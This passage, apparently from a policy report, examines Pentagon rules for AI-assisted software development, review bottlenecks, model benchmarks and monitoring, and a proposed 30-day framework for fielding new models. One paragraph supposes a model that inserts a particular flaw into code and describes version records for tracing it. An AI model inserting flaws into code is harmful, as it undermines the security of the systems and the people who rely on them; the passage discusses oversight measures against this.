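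Human review could become the new bottleneck. If an AI system wrote 4,000 lines of security-critical code a day and a careful reviewer could check 200 lines an hour, one day's output would take 20 hours to review. To limit the review load, the headquarters could keep the access software small and change it rarely, and let AI write other software freely.

Programmers may use only AI services that the Pentagon has explicitly authorized and whose makers followed the security requirements in the department's AI guide. This rule makes part of the mostly advisory guide binding, at least for tools that help write the department's own software. Vendors must also guarantee by contract that they will not use government data or prompts to train outside models. Teams must record which models and versions they used, so that if a model turns out to insert a particular flaw, staff can find the affected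 code.

The instruction also comes closer to requiring a check on behaviour than the cATO criteria do. For each "AI-enabled capability", the organization must define measurable performance benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring performance in use. This requirement appears under the heading of AI in software development, so it is unclear whether it covers an analysts' assistant or only programmers' tools. If it covers both, the headquarters would have a binding reason to install the gate for new weights.

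Developers remain fully accountable for any code they produce with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this as a sign that personnel could face consequences if things went badly. An authorizing official still issues the ATO. The paragraph on benchmarks assigns the work to organizations rather than a named official, and sets no result at which they must withdraw the capability.

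### Thirty days to field a new model

The 30-day target in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is the Pentagon's most demanding deadline for new models. The strategy's monthly board could waive a test that an authorizing official wanted, but the official would still be accountable for the authorization to operate (ATO).

A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on AI in defence legislation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how this would fit with the assessment framework that Congress ordered for June 2027. They also contrast the January strategy's line that "speed wins" with section 1513 of the 2026 act, under which the Pentagon must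 weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks.

Congress may put the 30-day goal into law. A May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The framework would include standard steps for taking on a vendor's model, adversarial testing, deployment at several classification levels, a streamlined authorization procedure that reuses existing evidence, and a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status. Negotiations on the act were still under way in July, according to Basumallik and colleagues, and the final law could change or drop the section.

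The bill sets thirty days as an objective, and approval would not become automatic after that. The framework would have to comply with existing testing rules. It would apply only to central platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil. The invented assistant serves a single mission, so its headquarters could take longer.

The bill would also provide missing evidence on delays. The AI office would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI systems on these platforms, and report to Congress on its progress every year from fiscal 2027 to 2030. If the reports listed testing time and waiting time separately, outsiders could see whether faster approval came from shorter queues or from fewer tests.

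The section on rapid deployment does not specify who accepts a model's risk or how to withdraw a model, but the registry would help staff find every platform running a faulty version. A separate section would set up a department-wide programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and weaknesses. Another would require new policies for AI that supports decisions on the use of force, including criteria for fielding a system quickly after its model, data or purpose changes. If analysts began using the hypothetical assistant to develop targets, those policies could apply to it even if it had few users.
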